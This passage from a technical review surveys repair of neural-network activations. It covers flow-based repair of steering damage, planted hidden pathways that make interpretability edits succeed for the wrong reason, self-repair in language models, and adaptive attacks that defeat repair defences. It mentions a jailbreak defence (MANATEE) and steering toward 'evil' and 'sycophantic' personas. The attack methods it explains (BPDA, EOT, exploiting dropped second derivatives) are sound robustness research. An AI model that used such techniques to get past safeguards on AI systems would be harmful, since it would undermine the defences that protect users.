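GLP is much closer to real activations than the SAE on Llama1B, but only somewhat closer on Llama8B. The measure uses only means and covariances, so a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score about as well as real activations. After 20 steps, generated activations look nearly the same as real ones when plotted along the two main directions of variation, but the plots show only two of 4,096 directions.

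A more useful test for repair is how much GLP harms activations that need no repair. Luo and colleagues passed clean Llama8B activations through the same procedure and put the results back into the model. The model's average log loss on the next token rose by 0.05 with GLP and by 0.20 with the SAE. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the model gave the right token about 5% less probability with GLP and 18% less with the SAE. When they used the same GLP on the version of Llama8B trained to follow instructions, the loss rose by 0.09.

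So GLP does little harm on clean input, given that half of what it receives is noise. It also has more than three times as many parameters as the SAE, which was designed for interpretation and gives up some accuracy to use few features.

Larger GLPs did better. For a training budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, the loss on Llama1B activations follows

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

The formula has a floor of 0.52 because even a perfect model can't predict the random noise exactly. Halving the gap to that floor takes about 60 times as much computation. The formula gives a loss of 0.76 for the largest run, which used about $2\times10^{19}$ operations. The best linear prediction of each coordinate's velocity from that coordinate alone would score $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, so GLP has learned a great deal about how coordinates vary together. Its steering results improved as the loss fell.

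### Repairing the damage from steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output toward some trait or topic. The vector often has to be as long as the activation, and the text then tends to break down into repetition. Given the opening "Also last year, the government announced plans", Llama8B steered toward positive sentiment wrote about building "a new 1,000,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros. With GLP and stronger steering, it wrote about plans for a railway line 1,000 km long.

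Luo and colleagues varied the steering strength with and without GLP and had a language model grade the outputs for the intended concept and fluency. They tested 500 SAE features, sentiment, and three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). In each setting, text steered with GLP expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. The benefit was largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

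Some of these outputs were still poor. In the paper's examples of the evil persona, the unrepaired model scored 34 out of 100 for fluency at steering strength 2, and the repaired model scored the same at strength 3. At this score, the repaired text stays grammatical for longer but rambles. Part of the extra strength presumably offsets what GLP removes, so concept scores at equal fluency are better evidence than the strengths.

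Luo and colleagues tested GLP only on damage from steering. There are reasons to expect a weaker result on activations from misspelled, noisy or adversarial input. Steering adds a vector to an otherwise intact activation, so what the model computed before that point is missing no information about the input. Part of the shift is also wanted, which suits GLP because it keeps shifts along the manifold and removes those that leave it. When the input is corrupted, the whole shift is unwanted, but GLP would still keep much of the part along the manifold, as closed-loop control does. GLP also repairs each token separately, which was a serious weakness of the shared corrections that Piórczyński and colleagues tried on image tokens.

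*MANATEE* (Kan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of repair to jailbreak prompts, which are adversarial inputs written to get past a model's safety training. It learns the gradient of the log density of hidden states from benign prompts, then uses diffusion to move unusual hidden states toward the benign region. The goal is a safe response, because a jailbreak prompt has no clean version whose answer the repair should restore. Success would therefore not show that GLP can recover an answer lost to noise.

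Other flow models from 2026 do the steering themselves instead of cleaning up activations afterwards. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) conditions the flow on a written description. It runs an activation partway back toward noise under one description, then forward again under another. This adds no random noise, so it should lose less content. But if the description stays the same, the forward path retraces the backward one and returns the original activation, damage included. GLP can repair activations only because its procedure adds random noise.

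*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow on the text it should produce, the task-based training described earlier. On AxBench, a test of steering toward thousands of concepts, judges grade the concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2, and the score combines the three. On concepts absent from training, the method scored 1.02 with the smaller of two Gemma models, compared with 0.76 for asking for the concept in the prompt. With the larger model, the scores were 1.11 and 1.09. Steering in a way that does less damage may therefore be better than repairing the damage later, though the paper does not compare its method with GLP.

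### Harmless and harmful departures from the manifold

GLP makes activations look natural, and the fluency of the model's output suggests that this helps. But later layers can still compute in an unusual way when an activation looks natural, and they can be unaffected by one that doesn't.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, first show how easily edits move activations off the manifold. For example, if clean activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) produces (1, 1). Both original points are on the disc's edge, but the patched point is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes. In real networks,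 they found that three common kinds of edit, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, moved the distribution of activations measurably away from the natural one.

Some of these departures don't matter because they don't affect the output of the later layers. In the earlier example, a coordinate was off by 5 but the answer didn't change.

Others are harmful because they switch on what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a network answers A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive and B otherwise. Natural A inputs give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and natural B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes

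$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4),$$

which is zero for all four.

Now suppose an experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that natural A inputs activate stay at zero, but the third unit, which no natural input activates, rises to 0.5 and alone makes the network give the expected answer, A. Projecting the edited activation onto the manifold, at the nearest point between the two A activations, gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then zero and the network answers B again, so the projection here shows that the edit's apparent success was false.

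The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, whose score is the third unit's output plus a context signal minus 1. With the edited activation, A and B both score 0.25. If the context signal is 0.5, C scores 0 and has no effect. If the signal is 0.8, C scores 0.3 and wins, but it would have scored −0.2 if the third unit were at zero. An edit or repair can therefore pass every test in one context and fail in another.

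Their remedy applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in activation space that is supposed to carry one variable, such as whether a noun is singular. It swaps the value along that direction between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as expected. They add a loss that pulls each edited activation $\hat h$ toward a natural target:

$$\mathcal L_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{CL}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}).$$

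The target $h_{CL}$, called a counterfactual latent, is the average of natural activations that have the values the edit is meant to produce. If the edit should make the noun plural and change nothing else, the target is the average of natural activations with a plural noun and the same other values.

Adding this loss with a small weight moved the edited activations of a seven-billion-parameter language model closer to the natural distribution without making DAS less accurate. In a small synthetic network, a version of the loss restricted to the learned directions cut the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed slightly above 99.7%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes absent from training.

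The loss doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell them apart. They say that even a smaller departure may switch on a hidden pathway. The target is an average of natural activations, which may not itself be natural.

### Planting a hidden pathway on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which edits succeeded for the wrong reason, so a detector of such edits can't be checked against known cases. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

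A planted unit reads the activation $x$ at a later layer along a direction $u$ and outputs

$$\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x-b).$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any of the benchmark's prompts. If that value is 2.0, for example, the threshold might be 2.3. The unit then stays at zero on every prompt and the model's behaviour doesn't change, but an edit that pushes the value to 3.3 makes the unit output 1. Each test adds 24 such units in one of four ways:

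- as new units that affect the answer directly
- as extra input to one existing neuron
- as extra input spread over 64 neurons
- as extra input spread over 128 neurons, with each neuron held within its natural range

After each edit, Liu and Chen run the model with the planted units on and then off. A successful edit counts as a wrong-mechanism success if turning the units off flips the answer. For example, suppose an edit should make the score for "are" higher than the score for "is". If "are" scores 2 points higher with the units on but 1 point lower with them off, the edit succeeded only because of the planted pathway.

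They then tested whether an edited activation's distance from natural ones could identify these cases. The table below covers the "he" or "she" task. Each score is the chance that a random wrong-mechanism success ranks above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The visible pathways are the first three kinds in the list.

| Model | Visible: distance at the edit | Visible: downstream test | In-range: distance at the edit | In-range: downstream test | In-range: with projection |
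|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance at the edited site does worse than guessing in every row, because the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen think this happens because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. On the "is" or "are" task, the same distance never scored above 0.62.

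This is a warning for any repair that aims at natural-looking activations, including GLP. Many of the wrong-mechanism successes occurred where the edited activation was already close to natural ones, which leaves such a repair little to correct. Liu and Chen mention GLP as another method that works at the edited site, but they did not test it. GLP also does more than measure a distance, because at a start level of 0.5 it replaces much of the fine detail in an activation. This could switch a planted pathway off or leave it on.

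### Looking for the damage further on

The downstream test in the table reruns the model while holding each later neuron within the range it had in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much the answer's lead drops. It doesn't evaluate the edited activation itself. Liu and Chen divide this drop by the typical lead on natural prompts. If the lead falls from 2 to −0.5 and the typical lead is 3, the result is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. A harmless edit gives zero because it doesn't change the later neurons.

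The test works well on the visible pathways, as expected, because they push neurons out of their natural range, and holding neurons within that range nearly switches the pathways off. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are the hard case because every neuron has a normal value and only the combination is unusual.

A second version of the test first projects each later layer's activation onto the local pattern of its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This helped considerably on both Pythia models and on the "is" or "are" task with Qwen2.5-7B, where the score rose from 0.63 to 0.85. Scores stayed near chance on the pronoun task with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and Liu and Chen regard the in-range case as unsolved. A learned model of whole activations at the later layers might do better than 30 neighbours, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

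The results for trained edits are the most relevant to repair, because a repair module trained on correct answers is also an optimised edit to activations. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted units. The shortcut was easier to learn to use by gradient descent than the model's own mechanism. A repair module could learn similar shortcuts if the network has any, and none of the task-trained modules described earlier came with a test for this.

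On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty that keeps later activations near the natural ones for the intended answer. It cut the pathway-dependent share of DAS successes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also barred DAS from using the direction that carries the genuine signal, the penalty made false successes rarer, but the remaining ones still depended almost entirely on the planted units. So a penalty on later layers works if the edit can succeed by using the genuine signal.

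It is much less clear how often such pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on later neurons outside their natural range, except with a restricted form of DAS on Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task did. Because these models have no planted units, nobody can confirm that those successes used the wrong mechanism. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because the measure caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through pathways whose neurons stayed within their natural range.

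Whether unusual computation matters depends on the purpose of the repair. Liu and Chen accept that it may be fine if the claim is only that an edit controls the output, and an operator who wants correct answers might agree. But a pathway that gives the right answer in testing may give a wrong one elsewhere, as Grant and colleagues' context example shows.

### Repair without any added module

Language models already compensate for some internal damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by replacing one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the score of the correct next token is easy to calculate. If that contribution is 0.5, removing it should lower the score by 0.5, provided nothing else changes. If the score falls by only 0.2, later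 parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

The experiment covered several families of models. For Pythia-1B, it used a million tokens of the model's training text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it rarely restored the removed head's full contribution. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens there was hardly any, and for others the score ended up higher than before the head was removed. In early layers, removing a head tended to make later parts work worse instead.

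Part of the effect comes from a component with no obvious repair function. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. If the original score is $\ell$ and the head's direct contribution changes by $\Delta$, the score changes by

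$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta.$$

With a score of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in length therefore makes up 0.19 of the missing 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when that output disappears.

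Neither mechanism recovers the lost vector. Rescaling amplifies what the rest of the model had already computed, so it helps only if other components favour the same answer. Self-repair also complicates some measurements described earlier, because later layers partly compensate for a corrupted component and can make an important one seem unimportant. Liu and Chen's downstream test has the same problem, since holding some neurons within range can make later ones compensate.

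Models can also report perturbations to their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed two sentences to eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, perturbed the activations during one of the sentences, and asked which it was. They perturbed every layer, either by adding Gaussian noise or by applying dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero and scales up the rest. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more once the perturbation was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

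Fornasiere and colleagues also asked easy questions about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals, to rule out the possibility that the perturbation drew the models toward the affected sentence whatever the question. Each model had a range of perturbation strengths at which it answered at least 95% of these questions correctly and could still locate the perturbation. For Llama3.1-8B with dropout, this range was 6% to 46% of coordinates. At least for most models, the perturbed sentence was also not just less likely text.

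When given a single sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model reported a perturbation in more than 12.6% of unperturbed cases. At the top of the range, most models reported noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66% of the time. A version of Olmo3.1-32B trained only to predict text already located perturbations better than chance, so this ability appears early in training.

The high accuracy on easy questions shows that the models tolerate a good deal of random damage, but it's unclear how they would do on questions that depend on fine detail. Later layers evidently carry information about whether earlier ones were disturbed. A repair module could use this information to decide when to intervene, but it would still need a way to correct the perturbation. The evidence so far covers random perturbations at many layers at once, which are much easier to detect than the structured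 shift from a misspelled prompt or a blurred image.

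## Do repairs withstand attacks designed against them?

An attacker who knows about a repair can choose a perturbation to defeat it. Most of the damage described so far did not depend on the repair. Fog and sensor noise are the same with or without a repair module, and many of the attacks were computed for the network without its repair.

Attacks designed against a repair are a much harder test than random noise. A repair that works on 999 of every 1,000 random perturbations does very well against noise, but an attacker only has to find the one that fails. The repair usually consists of the same differentiable parts as the rest of the network, so the attacker can use its gradients to search for that perturbation.

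### The repair becomes part of the target

Let $e$ be the layers before the repair map $r$, and $h$ the layers after it. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(h(r(e(x+\delta))),\,y\big),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $\epsilon$ is the budget. This is an ordinary attack on a network with one more layer. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image, and the slopes of $r$ are one factor in it.

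Gu and Rigazio (2014) pointed this out early in research on such attacks, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They attacked four small networks trained on handwritten digits, looking for the smallest changes that would make each network misclassify at least 99% of images. They then trained an autoencoder to turn attacked images back into clean ones and placed it in front of the network. The autoencoder cleans the input rather than the activations, but the same logic applies.

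The autoencoder worked very well on the attacks it was built for, and it also removed at least 90% of the errors caused by attacks on the other networks. An autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise reduced the error to between 5% and 12%. But Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its network as a single combined network.

| Network | Error under attack | Error after the autoencoder | Attack size, network alone | Attack size, with autoencoder |
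|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The new attacks needed only 40–59% of the original distortion, so the repaired networks were easier to attack than the unrepaired ones. Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder trained without regard to classification has more blind spots for that task. A repair can make a classifier easier to attack by amplifying the perturbation. For example, if a classifier changes its answer when its input moves by 0.8 in some direction, and the repair map has a slope of 2 in that direction, a perturbation of 0.4 is enough to change the answer.

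The paper's own remedy was to train the network with a penalty on the slopes of each layer. Attackers then needed 8–27% more distortion, but their attacks still succeeded on every image. Adding Gaussian noise to all layers during training did nearly as well on the one network where it was tested.

Success against a fixed attack mostly shows that the attack wasn't designed to counter the repair. Closed-loop control, for example, lost almost all its benefit once the attacker knew about it.

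### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the attacker's gradients are useless, even though damaging perturbations exist and may be easy to find. This is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Suppose a repair rounds an activation to the nearest multiple of 0.5, and the next layer outputs "dog" if the result is above 0.6 and "cat" otherwise. A clean value of 0.9 rounds to 1, which gives "dog". An attacker who can change the value by 0.2 could lower it to 0.7, which rounds to 0.5 and gives "cat". But rounding has a slope of zero at 0.9, so a gradient-based attack gets a gradient of zero, which doesn't show whether to raise or lower the value.

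Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real repair forward, but uses the slopes of a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Here a substitute with slope 1 is enough for the attacker to tell that the value should go down.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports results for Hyperprior, a defence that compresses and decompresses an image before a ResNet-50 classifies it. The classifier appeared fully robust to PGD with gradients computed through the defence, scoring 78.8% compared with 78.7% without an attack. But BPDA, which uses a substitute for the defence when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 10.9% when the substitute passed the gradient through unchanged and to 1.0% when it was a U-Net, a common image-processing network.

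Even without the BPDA result, it was evident that the white-box attack was broken. A black-box attack, made without access to the defence's gradients, lowered accuracy to 48.8%, and an attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less.

A repair that adds fresh noise every time it runs causes a different problem, because a gradient computed with one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), but this takes a lot of computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 attack steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 passes through the diffusion process for each image. The paper cites several studies finding that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences.

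### Attacking a repair that runs an optimisation

Some repairs find their correction by optimisation on each new input, as closed-loop control does. These are especially easy to test incorrectly. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain why. Starting from the corrupted vector $z_0$, such a repair takes steps

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla G(z_t),$$

where $G$ measures how unnatural the vector is and $\eta$ is the step size. The slope of one step is

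$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2G(z_t),$$

which contains second derivatives of $G$. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the default setting treats $\nabla G(z_t)$ as a constant once it has been computed. The second term then disappears from the attacker's gradient without any error message.

For example, let $G(z)=0.05z^2$ and $\eta=30$. One step gives $z_1=z_0-30(0.1z_0)=-2z_0$, so the true slope of $z_1$ with respect to $z_0$ is −2. If the software treats the gradient as a constant, the attacker gets a slope of +1. An attacker who wants to raise $z_1$ will therefore raise $z_0$, which lowers $z_1$. Averaging over more random draws wouldn't fix this, because the same term is missing from every draw.

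A proper adaptive attack on a repair therefore has several requirements:

- It targets the final answer of the complete system, repair included.
- Its gradients pass through every step of the repair, with BPDA only where a step has no useful slope.
- It averages over the repair's random draws.
- It runs until more steps no longer help.

Even then, the result is only an upper limit on robustness, since someone may find a better attack.

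*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion-based cleaners for web pages that an AI agent processes as images. Continuing the attack to 180 steps on 20 shopping pages lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one cleaner and 15 for another, so the original attack on the second cleaner had stopped too early.

The other check raises the budget until the attack ought to succeed. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 128 out of 255 brightness levels can turn any image uniformly grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. On ten pages, it fell to 30% and 35%. If guessing would score lower than that on this task, the attack failed to find changes that would have reduced accuracy further.

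### Denoisers guided by the network's own features

The best-known early method close to activation repair is the high-level representation guided denoiser, which Liao and colleagues published in 2018. It edits the image, but it is trained to make the activations in the classifier's later layers match those for the clean image. Matching pixels alone had worked poorly because the small remaining errors grew as they passed through the layers.

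The denoiser did well against attacks computed on classifiers without it. Athalye and Carlini re-evaluated it the same year by running PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%. An existing attack was enough because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network. It had been trained to match clean activations on one collection of attacked images, and the new attack produced images outside that collection.

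In 2019, Xie and colleagues instead put denoising blocks between the layers of an image classifier. Each block averages activations across positions with similar content, which reduces noise that differs between those positions, and adds the result back to the original activations. They trained the blocks and the classifier together on images altered to fool the combined network, so the training included attacks on the denoisers.

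Networks with denoising blocks did withstand white-box attacks, but most of their robustness came from adversarial training. The blocks added about three percentage points of accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with the same training without them. This small gain is better evidence than a large gain against an attack that doesn't take the repair into account.

### CLIPure: repairing one embedding

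CLIPure (2025) tests activation repair against attacks very directly, because it edits a single embedding. It works with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIPure moves the image embedding toward more likely embeddings before this comparison, and it needs no extra training.

Its developers chose the embedding over the pixels because of a theoretical argument. They describe the attack and the repair as two random processes running in opposite directions, and define the purification risk as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. They arrive at

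$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta t\;\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of attacked and clean inputs, and $\sigma^2\Delta t$ is the variance of the random part of a short step. The first term is small if the density is smooth. The second lowers the risk if attacked and clean inputs are far apart. By their measurements, that distance is several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for vision-language models, describes the theory as strong support for repairing embeddings.

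However, the derivation seems to contain a sign error. The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their first variables plus the average divergence between the second variables given the first, so the second term should be added. Something must be wrong, since the printed expression can be negative and a KL divergence can't. With a plus sign, a large distance between clean and attacked embeddings raises the risk.

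Even a correct formula would have a more basic limitation, because both terms depend on the attacked inputs used to measure them, and an attacker who knows about the repair would produce different inputs.

CLIPure has two versions, which estimate how likely an embedding is in different ways. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of CLIP's image embeddings from the image generator DALL-E 2. It adds noise to the embedding and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise, given the embedding of the blank caption "a photo of a". For an image embedding $z$ and noise $\varepsilon$, the estimate is

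$$\log p(z)\approx-\mathbb E\,\|\hat\varepsilon(z_t,t)-\varepsilon\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy embedding at noise level $t$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the prediction. Accurate predictions suggest a typical embedding.

CLIPure-Cos replaces the diffusion model with the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the blank caption's embedding. Both versions take ten gradient steps of size 30 and rescale the embedding to length 1 along the way, because CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings. CLIPure-Cos takes 14% longer than CLIP alone.

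On CIFAR-10, with attacks changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, CLIP's reported accuracy rose from 0% to 91.1% with CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% with CLIPure-Diff. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the two versions reached 72.6% and 65.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier defence. Reported accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

### Why CLIPure's results collapsed

Those numbers came from the gradient-based part of AutoAttack, run for 100 steps. The gradients did not pass correctly through the repair because CLIPure's code used PyTorch's default setting, which dropped the second derivatives at all ten repair steps.

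Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing terms and reran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both versions. They were promoting a competing defence, but CLIPure's developers have since confirmed the error in a correction to their paper. The correction adds results for the Square attack, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients.

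| CIFAR-10, up to 8 brightness levels | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| AutoAttack with incomplete gradients | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Square attack | under 4% | 74.6% |

There were already signs in the original results that the attack was not working properly. On a dataset of car models, CLIPure-Diff scored 65.9% when the attacker could change pixels by up to 2 levels and 66.3% when the limit was 4. Every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so a properly working attack should do at least as well with the larger budget. The developers first attributed the difference to randomness. The original tests used only the gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. The full suite also includes the Square attack, which would have exposed the weakness of CLIPure-Cos immediately.

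CLIPure-Diff's 74.6% is harder to interpret. The method averaged about 60% accuracy across 13 datasets under the Square attack, and its developers describe it as very robust, but they also report that BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. The two results most likely differ because the diffusion version draws new noise each time it runs, which gives unreliable feedback to an attack that tries a change and checks whether the score got worse. The noise could slow down an attacker who can only send queries, but it gives almost no protection against one who has a copy of the model.

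The comparison with other defences in that test also looks unreliable. Two adversarially trained versions of CLIP scored below 5% under attack, but they had identical clean accuracies on all 13 datasets, averaging 73.5%. In the original tests, their clean accuracies averaged 54.2% and 61.1%. Perhaps the later test loaded the ordinary CLIP weights by mistake.

### Why the cosine version had no effect

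CLIPure-Cos barely repairs anything, even when the attacker doesn't account for it. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding. If the embedding has length 1, the gradient's length is the sine of the angle between the embedding and that of the blank caption. With a step size of 30, each step therefore overshoots.

Suppose an image embedding is 80° from the blank caption. The first step adds a vector of length $30\sin 80^\circ\approx29.5$ perpendicular to the embedding, which turns it by 88°, to 8° past the caption. The second step turns it back by 77°, to 69° from the caption on its original side. After ten steps it is about 58° from the caption, again on its original side.

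All these moves stay in the plane that contains the image embedding $u$ and the blank caption $b$. Up to its length, the final embedding is therefore $\alpha u+\beta b$, and after an even number of steps in this example $\alpha$ is positive. Its score for a class with caption $c$ is

$$\alpha\,(u\cdot c)+\beta\,(b\cdot c).$$

The first term ranks the classes exactly as CLIP did before the repair. The second term is nearly the same for every class if the blank caption is about equally similar to all the class captions. The repair therefore changes few answers, right or wrong, for the same reason NEO's subtraction of a shared vector changed few classifications.

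The corrected results fit this. Averaged over the 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos scored 73.45% on clean images and 3.56% under the Square attack, compared with 73.48% and 3.61% for CLIP without repair. A repair that does almost nothing would have the same high clean accuracy, so that accuracy is not enough to show that the repair is gentle.

### Later defences and their tests

Wesego and Rooshenas do not dismiss all repairs that use optimisation. Their own method, TARO, uses it to clean images by moving them toward a combination of a diffusion model's outputs at several noise levels. The combination is meant to balance removing the attack against keeping detail.

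On CIFAR-10, the basic version with two noise levels kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but that attack approximated the gradient through the repair with a single step. Under AutoAttack with the full gradient, the same version kept 71.1%. A variant that adds a model of adversarial perturbations, trained on attacked images, kept 87.5%. The AutoAttack test used only 128 images, so its scores could easily be off by several points, but the basic version's 17-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

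TARO's developers also tried DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, hard-to-notice changes instead of limiting the change to each pixel. A standard diffusion cleaner, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, fell to 0.0%. Diffusion models produce natural-looking output from ordinary noisy input, but an attacker who differentiates through the model can steer that output, so it is not guaranteed to follow the clean distribution. The TARO variant kept 90.1% under this attack, on 64 images and three trials. All these figures are the developers' own, and no outside re-evaluation has yet confirmed them.

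*ATAC* (2025) describes another method that corrects CLIP's image embeddings at test time. It reports much better robustness than earlier defences on 13 datasets, and "nontrivial" robustness against adaptive attacks. CLIPure's original evaluation also included BPDA with EOT and reported accuracy above 93% under it, so listing an attack in a results table isn't enough to establish robustness. Someone would also have to check the gradients and run a gradient-free attack.

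### What a denoiser gains from knowing the attack

The defender's knowledge of the attack matters as well as the attacker's knowledge of the repair, because a repair trained on examples of an attack might undo it much better than one trained on ordinary noise. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on speech in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, using small changes to a recording that prevent a speaker-recognition network from identifying the voice. Their repairs work on the waveform rather than on the network's activations.

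The study compared removers with three levels of information about the attack. An ignorant remover has no examples of the attack. A semi-informed one can train on pairs of original and attacked recordings. A well-informed one trains together with the network that generates the perturbations.

They also used different methods to make the perturbations. One optimises a perturbation for each recording separately, using a many-step version of FGSM. Another, SSED, trains a network that produces a perturbation for any recording in one pass.

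The table shows results for male speakers. Waveform error is the mean squared difference from the original recording. Recognition error is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. It was 1.2% on the original recordings.

| Remover | Optimised: waveform error | Optimised: recognition error | SSED: waveform error | SSED: recognition error |
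|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 56.7% | 17.5 | 18.6% |
| Adding random noise | 138.9 | 13.0% | 133.7 | 4.9% |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 22.4 | 56.6% | 17.7 | 18.1% |
| Same denoiser trained on attacked pairs | 9.8 | 30.7% | 3.2 | 1.3% |

The denoiser trained on ordinary noise had almost no effect. Adversarial perturbations don't resemble background noise, so the denoiser hadn't learned to remove them. In Gu and Rigazio's experiments on digits, by contrast, training on Gaussian noise was enough to remove most fixed attacks. Handwritten digits are far simpler than speech, and the training noise was also different.

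Adding random noise made recognition much more accurate, but it increased the waveform's squared error relative to the original by a factor of six to eight. The noise presumably disrupts the precise pattern the attack depends on. It also lowered speech quality, so it helps with recognising the speaker but not with recovering the recording.

Training the denoiser on attacked pairs made it much more effective against SSED. It removed 82% of the squared perturbation, and recognition was almost as accurate as on the original recordings. A denoiser with the same architecture as the SSED generator removed 90%. Against the optimised perturbations, the denoiser trained on attacked pairs removed 57%, and recognition error was still 30.7%. A second denoiser design trained on the same kind of pairs more than tripled the waveform error.

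The likely reason is that SSED's perturbations are more predictable. SSED is a fixed network, so it perturbs similar recordings in similar ways, and another network can learn the pattern. Optimisation uses the recogniser's gradients to compute a separate perturbation for each recording, which leaves less of a pattern to learn.

When the generator and remover were trained together, the remover nearly eliminated the perturbations and restored the original speech. But this requires the generator to make perturbations that the remover can undo. That suits voice privacy, where a speaker may want to hide their identity from everyone except a chosen recipient. A hostile attacker would try to make perturbations that are hard to remove. In the other two settings, the perturbations were made without regard to the remover, so even the good result against SSED shows only that the remover works against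 a fixed attack.

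## Do repairs carry over to new shifts, and do they beat the alternatives?

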